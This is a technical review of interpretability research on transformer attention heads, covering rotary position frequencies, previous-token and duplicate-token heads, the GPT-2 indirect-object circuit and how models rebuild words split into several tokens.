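In this head, one plane accounts for much of the default attention to the start marker. The plane rotates about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over Gemma's full context of 8,000 tokens, so distance hardly affects its contribution. Before scaling, it adds about 25 to the start marker's score and subtracts about 85 from the score of any other token. This head would get a low previous-token score in a survey because apostrophes are rare, even though its attention depends on exact position.

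### Nearly identical keys in three models

The construction requires all keys to be the same, which seems implausible for a model that must distinguish tens of thousands of tokens. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, 2026) tested this requirement in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They looked for heads that gave an average of at least 0.1 of their attention to one fixed offset in 6,000-token texts.

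All three models had such heads at offsets below five. In Qwen2.5, for example, head 1.3 attends two tokens back. These heads qualify the survey evidence that longer offsets are rare, although a cut-off of 0.1 is low. Using a lower cut-off, Cheng and colleagues also found heads with offsets above 1,000, but these heads scored around 0.001. Equal attention to all visible tokens would give a score of about 0.0004 at an offset of 1,000.

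*WavePrune* (2026) defines a fixed-offset head more strictly. At least a fraction 1 − η of tokens must each place at least 1 − ε of their attention on the token at the chosen offset. When ε and η are small, this excludes heads with a high average but many exceptions.

When Cheng and colleagues replaced the texts with random tokens, most of the heads they had found kept more than half their original score, and many scored higher. The pattern therefore depends little on meaning or grammar. They then collected each head's queries and keys before rotation and measured how much of their total squared length lay along a single direction. In each model, this share averaged more than 90% for the queries, the keys or both, while other heads had lower shares.

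If both queries and keys are nearly constant, the score depends only on distance:

s(i, j) ≈ Σₗ Aₗ cos(gₗ(i − j) + φₗ)

Barbero and colleagues' construction is the case where all the cosines peak at the same offset. Cheng and colleagues found that high and medium frequencies produce the peaks in the trained heads and that low frequencies contribute little.

Only the queries or only the keys may be constant, which leaves some room for content to affect attention. If the keys are constant but the queries vary, the current token can change how sharply the head attends, but the identities of the tokens it could attend to don't affect their scores. If the queries are constant but the keys vary, the identity of the attended token can affect its score.

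Heads in the first layer get constant vectors in two ways. In Gemma and Llama, all token vectors share a component, and these heads' weights mostly pick out that component. In Qwen2.5, large bias vectors, which are the same for every token, dominate the queries and keys. This explanation covers only the first layer, where the input consists of token vectors alone.

### Removing the highest frequencies

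If previous-token heads need fast planes, leaving those planes unrotated should harm a model. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with some planes unrotated. The table gives each model's perplexity.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Highest quarter of frequencies removed | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Lowest quarter removed | 4.441 | 6.442 |
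| Lowest three-quarters removed | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| NoPE | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the highest quarter of the rotary frequencies lowered perplexity very slightly on Wikipedia. On FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, it raised perplexity by 0.025, about an eighth of the gap between RoPE and NoPE.

The small effect is surprising because the fastest remaining plane turns only 0.1 radians per token, so the tokens on either side of the target get 0.995 times the target's score. A head using this plane alone would need a target score of about 920 to limit each neighbour to 1% of the target's attention. With a plane that turns 1 radian per token, it would need a score of about 10.

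The retrained models may have found the preceding token another way, perhaps by using the causal mask and several layers, as NoPE models can. Previous-token heads may also matter less for perplexity than their sharp attention patterns suggest. Barbero and colleagues do not report whether the retrained models still had such heads, so the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

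The opposite experiment kept only the highest quarter of frequencies and closed 83% of the gap between NoPE and RoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2. Fast planes are therefore enough for most of RoPE's benefit, but a model can also do well without them. Gemma 7B uses the highest frequencies for its positional heads, but other models could solve the same problem differently.

### Positional and symbolic attention

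*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines when attention depends only on position or only on content. For a fixed current token, let a(k, j) be the score that token k would receive if it stood at position j. A head is positional on a given text if a(k, j) is the same for every token k, and symbolic if a(k, j) is the same for every position j. A perfect previous-token head is positional, and a duplicate-token head that ignores distance is symbolic. A first-layer head with no position encoding (NoPE) is always symbolic.

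A head can be both positional and symbolic only if all its scores for earlier tokens are equal. Let a(k, j) be the score when token k is at position j, so the actual score at position j is a(j, j). If the head is positional, replacing token j with token k doesn't change the score, so a(j, j) = a(k, j). If the head is also symbolic, moving token k back to its own position doesn't change the score, so a(k, j) = a(k, k). Any two positions therefore have the same score.

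The theorem extends this to heads that are only approximately positional or symbolic. With j and k chosen at random,

Var a(j, j) ≤ E[(a(j, j) − a(k, j))²] + E[(a(k, j) − a(k, k))²]

The first term on the right measures how far the head is from being positional, and the second measures how far it is from being symbolic. If both are small, the scores vary little.

In long texts, however, a small variance does not guarantee that attention is spread evenly. With 100 positions, a head with a lead of 9.2 attends sharply, yet the variance of its scores over the 99 earlier positions is only about 0.85. The approximate theorem is therefore less informative about a sharp head as the text grows.

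The theorem also allows a head to be neither positional nor symbolic, as with Gemma's apostrophe head. Replacing the apostrophe with another word lowers the score at the preceding position, so the head is not positional. Moving the apostrophe further back lowers the apostrophe's score, so the head is not symbolic either.

### Scores in Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3

Urrutia and colleagues applied these definitions to trained models by giving the models 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one of the people. They swapped pairs of sentences and recorded how the final token's attention to the two positions changed. The positional score is high if the attention stays at the same positions, and the symbolic score is high if it moves with the sentences. Both scores are cosine similarities, with more weight given to swaps between sentences that receive very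 different amounts of attention.

Suppose two sentences receive attention in the ratio 9 to 1. If the two positions keep that ratio after the sentences are swapped, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is about 0.22. If the sentences receive equal attention, both scores are 1.

In Gemma 2 2B, early heads were mostly positional and late heads mostly symbolic, and the two scores were negatively correlated. When the question was about the first person, symbolic behaviour was dominant in this model and in the Qwen2 and Llama 3.2 models. In Gemma, behaviour became more positional as the question moved to people later in the list.

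Urrutia and colleagues also calculated the scores separately for each frequency. Low frequencies were mostly symbolic, and moderately high frequencies were mostly positional. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly even attention. This result seems to conflict with the sharp positional heads that Barbero and colleagues found at the highest frequencies.

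The measurement method may explain part of the difference. Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over whole sentences. A sentence has about as many tokens as the fastest plane takes to complete a turn, so averaging would largely cancel that plane's peaks and troughs. Many heads also have very short arrows in the fast planes, which would make their scores nearly equal anyway.

Another reason the test is not well suited to previous-token heads is that the final token comes after the question, so the token just before it is not in any of the swapped sentences. A perfect previous-token head's scores would therefore depend on the small amount of attention it had left for those sentences. The results show a general link between frequency and behaviour, but they do not identify heads with a fixed offset of one.

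Small models trained on a single task give more direct evidence that frequency matters. In one task, the last token names a position and the model must return the symbol there. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a symbolic head cannot do this, and that a positional head with one RoPE plane can. The plane must rotate by less than 2π/n radians per token in a text of n tokens, or two positions could get the same attention score. One-head models trained on texts of 33 tokens failed at this task when the frequency was too low. On a second task, finding a symbol by its identity, they failed when the frequency was too high.

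For 33 tokens, the limit is 0.19 radians per token, at which a neighbouring position still scores 0.98. A single plane can therefore avoid high scores at distant positions or clearly distinguish neighbouring positions, but not both.

A head can also combine the two kinds of attention. Urrutia and colleagues prove that two planes are enough to find the most recent of two earlier copies of a symbol. One plane does not rotate and compares symbols, while the other rotates slowly and favours the nearer copy. A duplicate-token head that attends more to recent copies could work this way, but the proof does not show that any trained head does.

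### Different frequencies for different heads

Standard RoPE gives every head the same frequencies, even though a previous-token head and a head that attends to the whole text need different ones. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets each head learn its own frequencies and how strongly to sharpen its attention as the text gets longer.

In the first experiment, a one-head model was trained to report whether a marked token lay within a certain range of positions. With standard RoPE, the model mainly used one of its four planes, and it used lower frequencies for wider ranges. When it could learn its frequencies, it used all four planes and was more accurate.

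Heads in Llama 3 8B differ in a similar way. Head 29.17 uses only a few frequencies, and the effective number of tokens it attends to stays at one or two however long the text is. Head 0.13 uses its frequencies more evenly, and its effective number of tokens grows with the text to several hundred.

In models with 430 million to 2.7 billion parameters, learned frequencies and sharpening gave the best average accuracy over seven benchmarks. Deeper layers tended to learn lower frequencies. These results support giving heads different frequencies, but they do not show how much of the gain comes from previous-token heads.

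Shared frequencies cause a more specific problem when developers adapt a model to longer texts. A common method slows the rotation so that distant positions stay within the range of angles the model saw in training. In the simplest version, every plane slows by the same factor f. A previous-token head whose query is still turned back by the original angle then scores

Σₗ cₗ cos(gₗ((i − j)/f − 1))

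which peaks f tokens back. Slowing the planes by a factor of four would therefore turn an ideal previous-token head into a head with an offset of four. Wang and colleagues describe this drift as a reason to adjust each head separately. Starting from a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they froze its other weights and trained only the frequencies and sharpening. The adapted model handled long texts better than one adapted with YaRN, a standard method that makes the same adjustment to every head, and kept its performance on short texts.

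## Interventions on the circuits these heads feed

To find out how later components use a head's output, researchers change that output while the model runs and measure how the model's prediction changes. The most detailed work of this kind uses unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Duplicate-token and previous-token heads contribute to this answer by helping the model avoid predicting "John".

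### Path patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one sentence but replaces a head's output with its output from another sentence. Every later component can react to the change, so the result does not show which of them used the head. Path patching, which *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced, limits the change to one connection. To test whether an early head affects the queries of a later one, for example, it takes three steps:

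1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save what every head does.
2. Run the original sentence again with the early head's output taken from the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. Save the queries that the later head would now compute.
3. Run the original sentence once more with those queries in the later head, and let everything after it respond normally.

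The MLPs respond normally throughout, so a "direct" connection between two heads can pass through them. The altered sentences have the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

The outcome measure is the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the final softmax. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model scores the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

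### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* traced the circuit backwards from the prediction. It first patched the connections to the output, which identified three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10. At the final "to", these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Patching the name movers' queries then identified four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), which give about half their attention to the second "John". When the patch removes their signal, the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the S-inhibition heads normally suppress attention to that name.

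The inhibition heads get their information from the values they read at the second "John", and four earlier heads strongly affect those values. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" showed that the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 affect those keys.

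| Group | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect on later heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Marks the repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Lets induction heads find "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Marks the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Suppresses attention to "John" |
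| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |

An induction head normally raises the probability of the token it attends to, but here that token is "went", which would be a poor continuation. In this circuit, the inhibition heads instead use the output of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 as a second sign that "John" has occurred before.

The full circuit has 26 heads. The others include 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which act through the inhibition heads' keys and may help them find the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect these keys, but their effect works against the correct answer.

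*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) supports two of these roles by splitting the weights into small components that each respond to or write something recognisable. In head 3.0, a component that responds to "John" drives one that writes "duplicate name", which is the head's main role. In head 4.11, attention from "went" to "John" depends on components for "name" and "follow a name". Removing these components suppressed attention to the previous token, which suggests that even GPT-2 small's most precise previous-token head is not purely positional. The test also removed two components that are active on many kinds of token, so it does not show how much the name components matter by themselves.

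### Removing whole groups of heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* measured how much each group of heads matters by switching off everything outside the circuit and then removing groups from the circuit itself. It switched off a head by replacing its output with its average over altered sentences of the same form. The circuit alone has a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

| Group removed | Logit difference | With the most useful head put back |
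|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | |
| Duplicate-token (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 | 1.90 (head 0.1) |
| Previous-token (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 | 2.28 (head 4.11) |
| Induction (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 | 2.12 (head 5.5) |
| S-inhibition (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 | 1.01 (head 8.10) |

Removing the two previous-token heads reduces the circuit's logit difference by 58%, and removing the three duplicate-token heads reduces it by 81%, so neither route can make up for the loss of the other within the circuit. Removing the previous-token heads reduces the logit difference less than removing the induction heads does, as expected if the previous-token heads work mainly through the induction heads.

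These losses may overstate the heads' importance in the full model, where other heads can compensate. In the study, removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function.

The study also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently, which would mean that the circuit is incomplete. It listed four such groups, each containing head 2.2, head 4.11 or both, possibly because the full model can use the less precise previous-token heads that the circuit leaves out.

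### Position and token signals

The inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John" (a token signal) or to the place where "John" first appeared (a position signal). To separate the two signals, *Interpretability in the Wild* patched in the inhibition heads' output from sentences that changed one and kept the other. For example, swapping the first two names inverts the position signal, and using new names in the same places makes the token signal irrelevant. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

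| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John" on average, but inverting the token signal is not. A simple sum fits all six values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · token

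Each signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and a random token signal counts as 0. The position signal contributes about 70% of the total.

The position signal comes from the early heads. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with an altered position signal produced a drop at least 88% as large as patching the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced a drop less than 8% as large. The inhibition heads can probably read the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

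*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the "position" signal encodes whether the repeated name came after the word "and". In a test of this explanation, the model kept 93% of its logit difference. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", having ruled out absolute position. Adding a longer opening to every sentence had left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57.

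If they are right, the heads that carry the signal must copy more than position vectors. Head 0.1 is in the first layer, so it can copy the first "John" and its position but not the fact that "and" came before that "John". Head 3.0 could copy that fact if an earlier previous-token head had already written it at the first "John". Previous-token heads might then contribute to the duplicate-token route as well as to induction, but nobody appears to have tested this.

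*Talking Heads* found that the signal uses very few dimensions. It split each head's OV matrix into 64 components and measured how strongly later heads read each one. The inhibition heads read mainly two of head 3.0's components. Adding a vector built from those two components at the first mention of either name changed which name the model avoided. Scaling one component of head 8.10 similarly switched the avoided name between the first and the second, whatever the names were.

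The same method found no narrow channel from previous-token heads to induction heads. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 possible tokens came before, whereas the inhibition heads only need information on which of two names to avoid.

### The pointer form of induction

Heads can also use a position signal to copy text. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses the query-based route to induction, which they call "pointer-arithmetic". In a text of the form A B … A, a duplicate-token head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head attends to the token right after the first A, which is B.

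Suppose the earlier A is at position j and W_OV belongs to the duplicate-token head. The induction head's score for position m then gains the term

(W_OV p_j)ᵀ W_QK p_m

which must be largest at m = j + 1. For wave-shaped position vectors, the one-step rotation that a previous-token head can use also works here, in the opposite direction, and a wave with frequency ω contributes cos(ω(m − j − 1)). The table compares this with the more familiar form, which uses a previous-token head.

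| | Previous-token form | Pointer form |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head acts | At B | At the later A |
| What it copies | The identity of A | The position of the earlier A |
| What it changes in the induction head | The key at B | The query at the later A |
| Which head makes the one-step shift | The earlier head | The induction head |

The pointer form should work less well when A has occurred several times. A duplicate-token head that attends equally to copies at positions 100 and 200 writes the average of two position vectors, which may not clearly indicate either position. In the previous-token form, the token after each copy has its own matching key.

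Two experiments suggest that GPT-2 small relies mostly on the previous-token form. The pointer form requires heads that affect the induction heads' queries at the second "John" in the name circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* looked for such heads and found no significant effect. GPT-2 small could also still repeat a phrase after its position vectors were blurred, so the repetition can't depend on a precise one-step shift in those vectors. Neither result rules out pointer heads on other kinds of text.

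Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, also tested the previous-token form in two-layer attention-only models, in a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Replacing a previous-token head's attention scores with exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the performance that the model loses without the head. In these models, "attends to the previous token" therefore almost completely describes the attention pattern the head needs. A simple rule for the induction head recovered only about 65%.

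### The same signal with the opposite effect

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* examined a task in which a repeated word marks what to look for, rather than a word to avoid as in the name task. The prompt starts with a worked example to show that the answer should be a colour. It then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

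The study used GPT-2 medium and first confirmed that the name circuit also exists there. In the colour task, duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 attend from the second "pencil" to the first one or to the token after it. Three "content gatherer" heads then carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it directs the mover heads towards "blue". In the name task, inhibition heads use the same kind of information to direct the mover heads away from "John".

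In the study, 25 of the 32 most important heads for each task (the top 2%) were the same. The main difference was that three content gatherers replaced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The 78% overlap depends on the 2% cut-off, but it shows that whether the model repeats or avoids a word depends on which heads read the duplicate-token heads' output.

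GPT-2 medium answers only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always names one of the three colours. Blocking the information that the content gatherers carry reduced accuracy to 35%, about the level of guessing. The researchers then forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts. Because the researchers specified which colours were wrong, this experiment shows that the later part of the circuit works on a new task, but not that the model can find the wrong colours by itself.

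### Sentences that repeat both names

*Interpretability in the Wild* summarised the circuit as a three-step procedure: list the names, remove any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. If both names occur twice, the procedure leaves no name to output. The study tested this case by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence about John.

| Passage | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
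|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of "John" | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of "Mary" | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The extra "Mary" causes many more errors but the extra "John" does not, so the length of the passage does not explain the errors. A model that followed the procedure literally would perform at chance, but GPT-2 small still ranks the correct name higher more than three-quarters of the time. When "Mary was happy" is added before the last clause of the example sentence, the model still answers "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

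A 2026 experiment put the extra name inside a place name, where it should not affect the answer. It compared sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with the same sentences about "Cedar Park". The duplicate-token heads responded to the incidental "Mary" about as strongly as to a real repeat of the subject. They gave 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention to the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none in the control sentences. But accuracy over 128 matched pairs fell only from 95.4% to 94.5%, or about one sentence. The logit difference fell by 0.23 on average, a tenth of the fall in the passages with an extra sentence.

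A duplicate-token head writes its mark at the position of the repeat, so the mark should affect the answer only if the inhibition heads attend to that position. In the "Mary Park" sentences, the inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John". In the longer passages they also attended to the second "Mary", which may be why errors were more common. If this explanation is right, the three-step procedure describes the circuit poorly, because the model does not remove every repeated name. But the "Mary Park" experiment recorded only attention and predictions, so confirming the explanation would require patching.

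It is also unclear why the inhibition heads attend more to one extra "Mary" than to the other. The extra "Mary" is the subject of a sentence in the longer passages, as "John" is in the last clause, but part of a place name in "Mary Park". *Interpretability in the Wild* lists the inhibition heads' attention patterns among its unexplained findings.

### Simpler solutions in small trained models

Transformers can also do the task with circuits different from GPT-2 small's. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences containing two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker where the model must output the other name. A one-layer model with one head could only guess between the two names, while a one-layer model with two heads was always correct.

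At the final marker, the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names. The second head writes roughly the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 · correct

The task does not require a duplicate-token head that feeds an inhibition head, because a one-layer model can do it without any later head to read the first one's output. Mamba, which has no attention heads, can do it too. GPT-2 small may have used this two-step circuit because it had already learned to detect repeats for other purposes. Adhikari likewise suggests that training on many tasks produces more complicated circuits than one task needs.

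The comparison is limited because the small models' task used only six names and a fixed order, and they saw all 60 possible sequences in training. A two-layer model with one head per layer did learn to pass information between layers. Its accuracy collapsed when Adhikari blocked the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries or values. Blocking its contribution to the keys reduced accuracy by only about 27%.

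### From one task to ordinary text

Even for this task, the published circuit reproduces the model's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced the heads outside the circuit with their averages and compared the resulting answers with the full model's. The answers matched in 99.5% of the cases that GPT-2 small gets right, but in only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. In a separate test, adding 63 combinations of heads and positions to the circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, with almost no loss of agreement on correct answers. The heads left out of the circuit therefore have specific effects on the model's choices.

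Variengien, a co-author of *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which keeps only the connections in a proposed explanation and scrambles the rest. The logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original, and varied widely between sentences. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is still among the best small sets of connections for explaining the behaviour, but that many other connections matter too.

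These interventions show that a signal matters for a particular task, but they cannot show what a head usually does, because every standard test sentence comes from one of 15 templates and contains a repeated name. A head that mostly does something else would produce the same results. Averaging a head's output over sentences of the same template also preserves anything the head contributes to grammar, so the test cannot detect that contribution.

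*Talking Heads* found that on web pages, the inhibition heads, which receive the signal, are active mainly in lists and other places where a repetition would be wrong. At a comma, for example, they attend to items already named. Duplicate-token heads could be supplying the signal there too, but items in a list usually differ from one another, so the inhibition heads may often work without it. Patching heads 0.1 and 3.0 on web text, rather than on sentences about Mary and John, would show how often the inhibition heads depend on the signal.

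## Interventions on words split into several tokens

Almost every text contains words that the tokenizer has split into several tokens. A model must join those tokens before it can use the word's meaning, and attending to the previous token is an obvious first step. Patching experiments on Llama 2 7B show that a few heads in layer 1 copy information from one token of a word to the next, and that the MLPs then combine the tokens' information. Layer 1 attention between separate words has much less effect. The heads could therefore be general previous-token heads whose output matters most inside words, or heads that specialise in joining the tokens of a word.

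### Why words need rebuilding

Tokenizer vocabularies are based on how often strings of letters occur, so the pieces of a word often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2 7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it splits "Hawaii" into two pieces but lower-case "hawaii" into four. Models handle such splits surprisingly well. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split the text of 20 benchmarks at random places, and instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance.

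Detokenization takes place mainly at a word's last piece, because the causal mask makes that the first position from which the whole word is visible. It needs both attention and an MLP. At the last piece, the MLP has no access to the earlier ones until a head has copied something about them there. Copying alone only adds vectors together, and recognising a particular combination requires a non-linear step. A single neuron can do this for the term "social security" by computing

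ReLU(x + y − 1)

where x is 1 if the previous token is "social", y is 1 if the current token is "security", and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 only if both words are present. At "security", the model can compute x only if a head has attended to the token before.

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" after finding early neurons that respond to the last piece of a word, such as "ing" in "Trend|ing" (the bar marks the split). Near the output they found neurons that do the reverse, such as one that responds to "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

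For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia models for neurons that respond to the term but not to either word in other pairs. They found many, but these neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the test. A limited number of neurons can therefore recognise a very large number of combinations, as long as attention supplies the previous token's identity. The model would not need a separate head for each word, or even for each type of word.

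### What changes at a word's last piece

Feucht et al. (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to identify nearby tokens from the residual stream at each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a split word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current and the previous token dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. They call this "erasure" and suggest that a representation of the whole word overwrites the pieces.

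The drop does not prove that the model has lost the information, because a probe can also fail when the information has changed form. The results for single-token names are more informative about previous-token heads. At these names, the probes identified the preceding token at rates near 100%, so information about the previous token also reaches tokens that are whole words, and heads do not copy it only within words.

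*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text and measured how much attention the second token gave to the first in Llama 2 7B. It compared this with the attention that single-token words gave to the token before them. Attention within split words was significantly higher in layers 1 and 2, but lower from layer 3 to layer 17. These figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, so the early difference could come from a few specialised heads or from small contributions by many heads.

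Kaplan and colleagues also tested the MLPs' role in the process. They split single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" before the suffix, as in "eat|ing", and checked whether the residual stream at the suffix came to resemble the vocabulary vector of the whole word. It did for 85% of words. In about 5% of layers, the MLP output matched the whole word. Removing these outputs reduced the figure to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

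### A measure for split words

These studies located detokenization in the early layers but did not show which heads supply the information. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) investigated this by splitting words that also exist as a single token, so that the unsplit word provides a reference for what the model should compute. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual vector at the last piece of the split word and the one at the unsplit token, both taken from the second-to-last layer.

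Canonicity depends on where the split falls. After "ad|vanced", Llama 2 7B predicts almost the same next tokens as after the unsplit word. After "advance|d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the beginning of "draft" or "diet". Across all the words, the most likely next token was the same as after the unsplit word for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

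Busigin and Pinter then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a piece:

| Pair type | Successful split | Failed split | What differs at the last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same second piece | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | Only what attention brings from the first piece |
| Same first piece | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | Mainly the last piece's own token vector |

The numbers are canonicity scores. There were more than 6,000 pairs of each type, and each input consisted of a start marker and the two pieces. For each pair, the experiment copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run. If the component carries the information that matters, the model's representation of "err|or" should move towards "poor". With c as the similarity to the successful word,

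gap closed = (c after patching − c of failed split) / (c of successful split − c of failed split)

### Layer 1 of Llama 2 7B

In pairs such as "po|or" and "err|or", patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits. This closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component in any layer. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8%. The patched model's most likely next token matched that of the unsplit successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%.

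Three of the layer's 32 heads account for most of this effect. Patching head 1.27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 1.24 and 1.28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so their effects reinforce one another.

The output of these heads has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 to the vocabulary vector of the whole word. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the similarity of two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.016, so the alignment is real but weak. Busigin and Pinter describe it as a nudge in the right direction.

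Pairs such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od" show where the model combines the pieces. Because the first piece is the same, the attention output of layer 1 barely differs within a pair, and patching it closes only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the layer's MLP closes 53%. The attention output therefore carries information about the first piece, but not about whether the pieces form a word. The MLP combines this information with the second piece.

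Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that MLPs retrieve words from an "inner lexicon". They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a threshold or a step. But scaling a vector after the MLP has computed it would have a smooth effect even if the vector came from a lookup. Gradually changing the MLP's input would be a better test.

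### Relays in longer words

Heads that attend exactly one token back could carry information from the first piece of a six-piece word to the last only by forming a chain over several layers. To test for this, Busigin and Pinter split words into as many as six pieces and made pairs that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They corrupted the successful run by replacing the residual stream at the middle pieces with the one from the failed run. The middle tokens are the same in both runs, so any harm must come from information those positions had picked up from the first piece.

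Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each position, as expected if information moves along the word step by step. Corrupting all the middle pieces at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each piece separately, so the middle pieces can partly substitute for one another as relays.

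Busigin and Pinter measured the required depth as the first layer at which patching the whole residual stream at a word's last piece closes at least 80% of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words, and layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece therefore adds three layers, and the next three pieces together add one. A simple chain does not explain this pattern. If one-step heads started in layer 1 and every later layer moved the information one piece further, the information would reach the end of a three-piece word in layer 2 and the end of a six-piece word in layer 5.

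Heads that attend several tokens back could explain why long words need so few extra layers. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes one such head in Pythia 2.8B, head 2.5. At the last piece of a four-piece word, this head attends most strongly to the first piece and progressively less to the nearer ones. Measuring only attention to the preceding token would understate its role in joining the pieces of a word.

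### Twelve models and three position methods

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but at widely varying depths. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching the last piece's residual stream closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Position method | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, GPT-J 6B, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
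| ALiBi | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | GPT-2 Large and XL, GPT-Neo 1.3B, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

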